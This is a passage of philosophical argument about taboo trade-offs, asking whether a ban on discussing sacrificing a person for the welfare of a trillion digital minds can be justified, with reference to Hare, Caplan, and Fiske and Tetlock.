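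A ban on even discussing the trade would be useful for much the same reason. A company that stood to gain from the killing would have an incentive to exaggerate *n*, and nobody could easily check how many good hours a trillion digital minds had enjoyed. The company couldn't use a false estimate to persuade officials who refused to hear the offer.

But Hare's argument depends on human error, which the test case excludes by making the gains certain. If fallibility is the only reason for the taboo, an agent who knew that *n* was a trillion would have no reason to refuse the trade. The taboo can rule out the trade even then only if it protects a constraint that holds for some other reason, such as a duty owed to the victim. Caplan, who favours markets in organs, still thinks it wrong to murder innocent people for their organs, however many lives this would save, and says that no talk of complex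 trade-offs will change his mind. He kept this taboo and dropped the one against selling organs by asking what each protects.

Taboos also have a practical weakness, because officials with limited budgets have to make some of the forbidden trades anyway. Fiske and Tetlock describe how officials avoid blame by delaying the decision, passing it to someone else, or describing it so vaguely that nobody notices the trade. Honesty is often the worst strategy for avoiding blame. In another study that Caplan reports, politicians who explained a difficult abortion trade-off in detail lost the trust of their own side and gained little from their opponents. A taboo on pricing lives may therefore stop a government from saying that it has sacrificed someone to benefit digital minds, without preventing the sacrifice.
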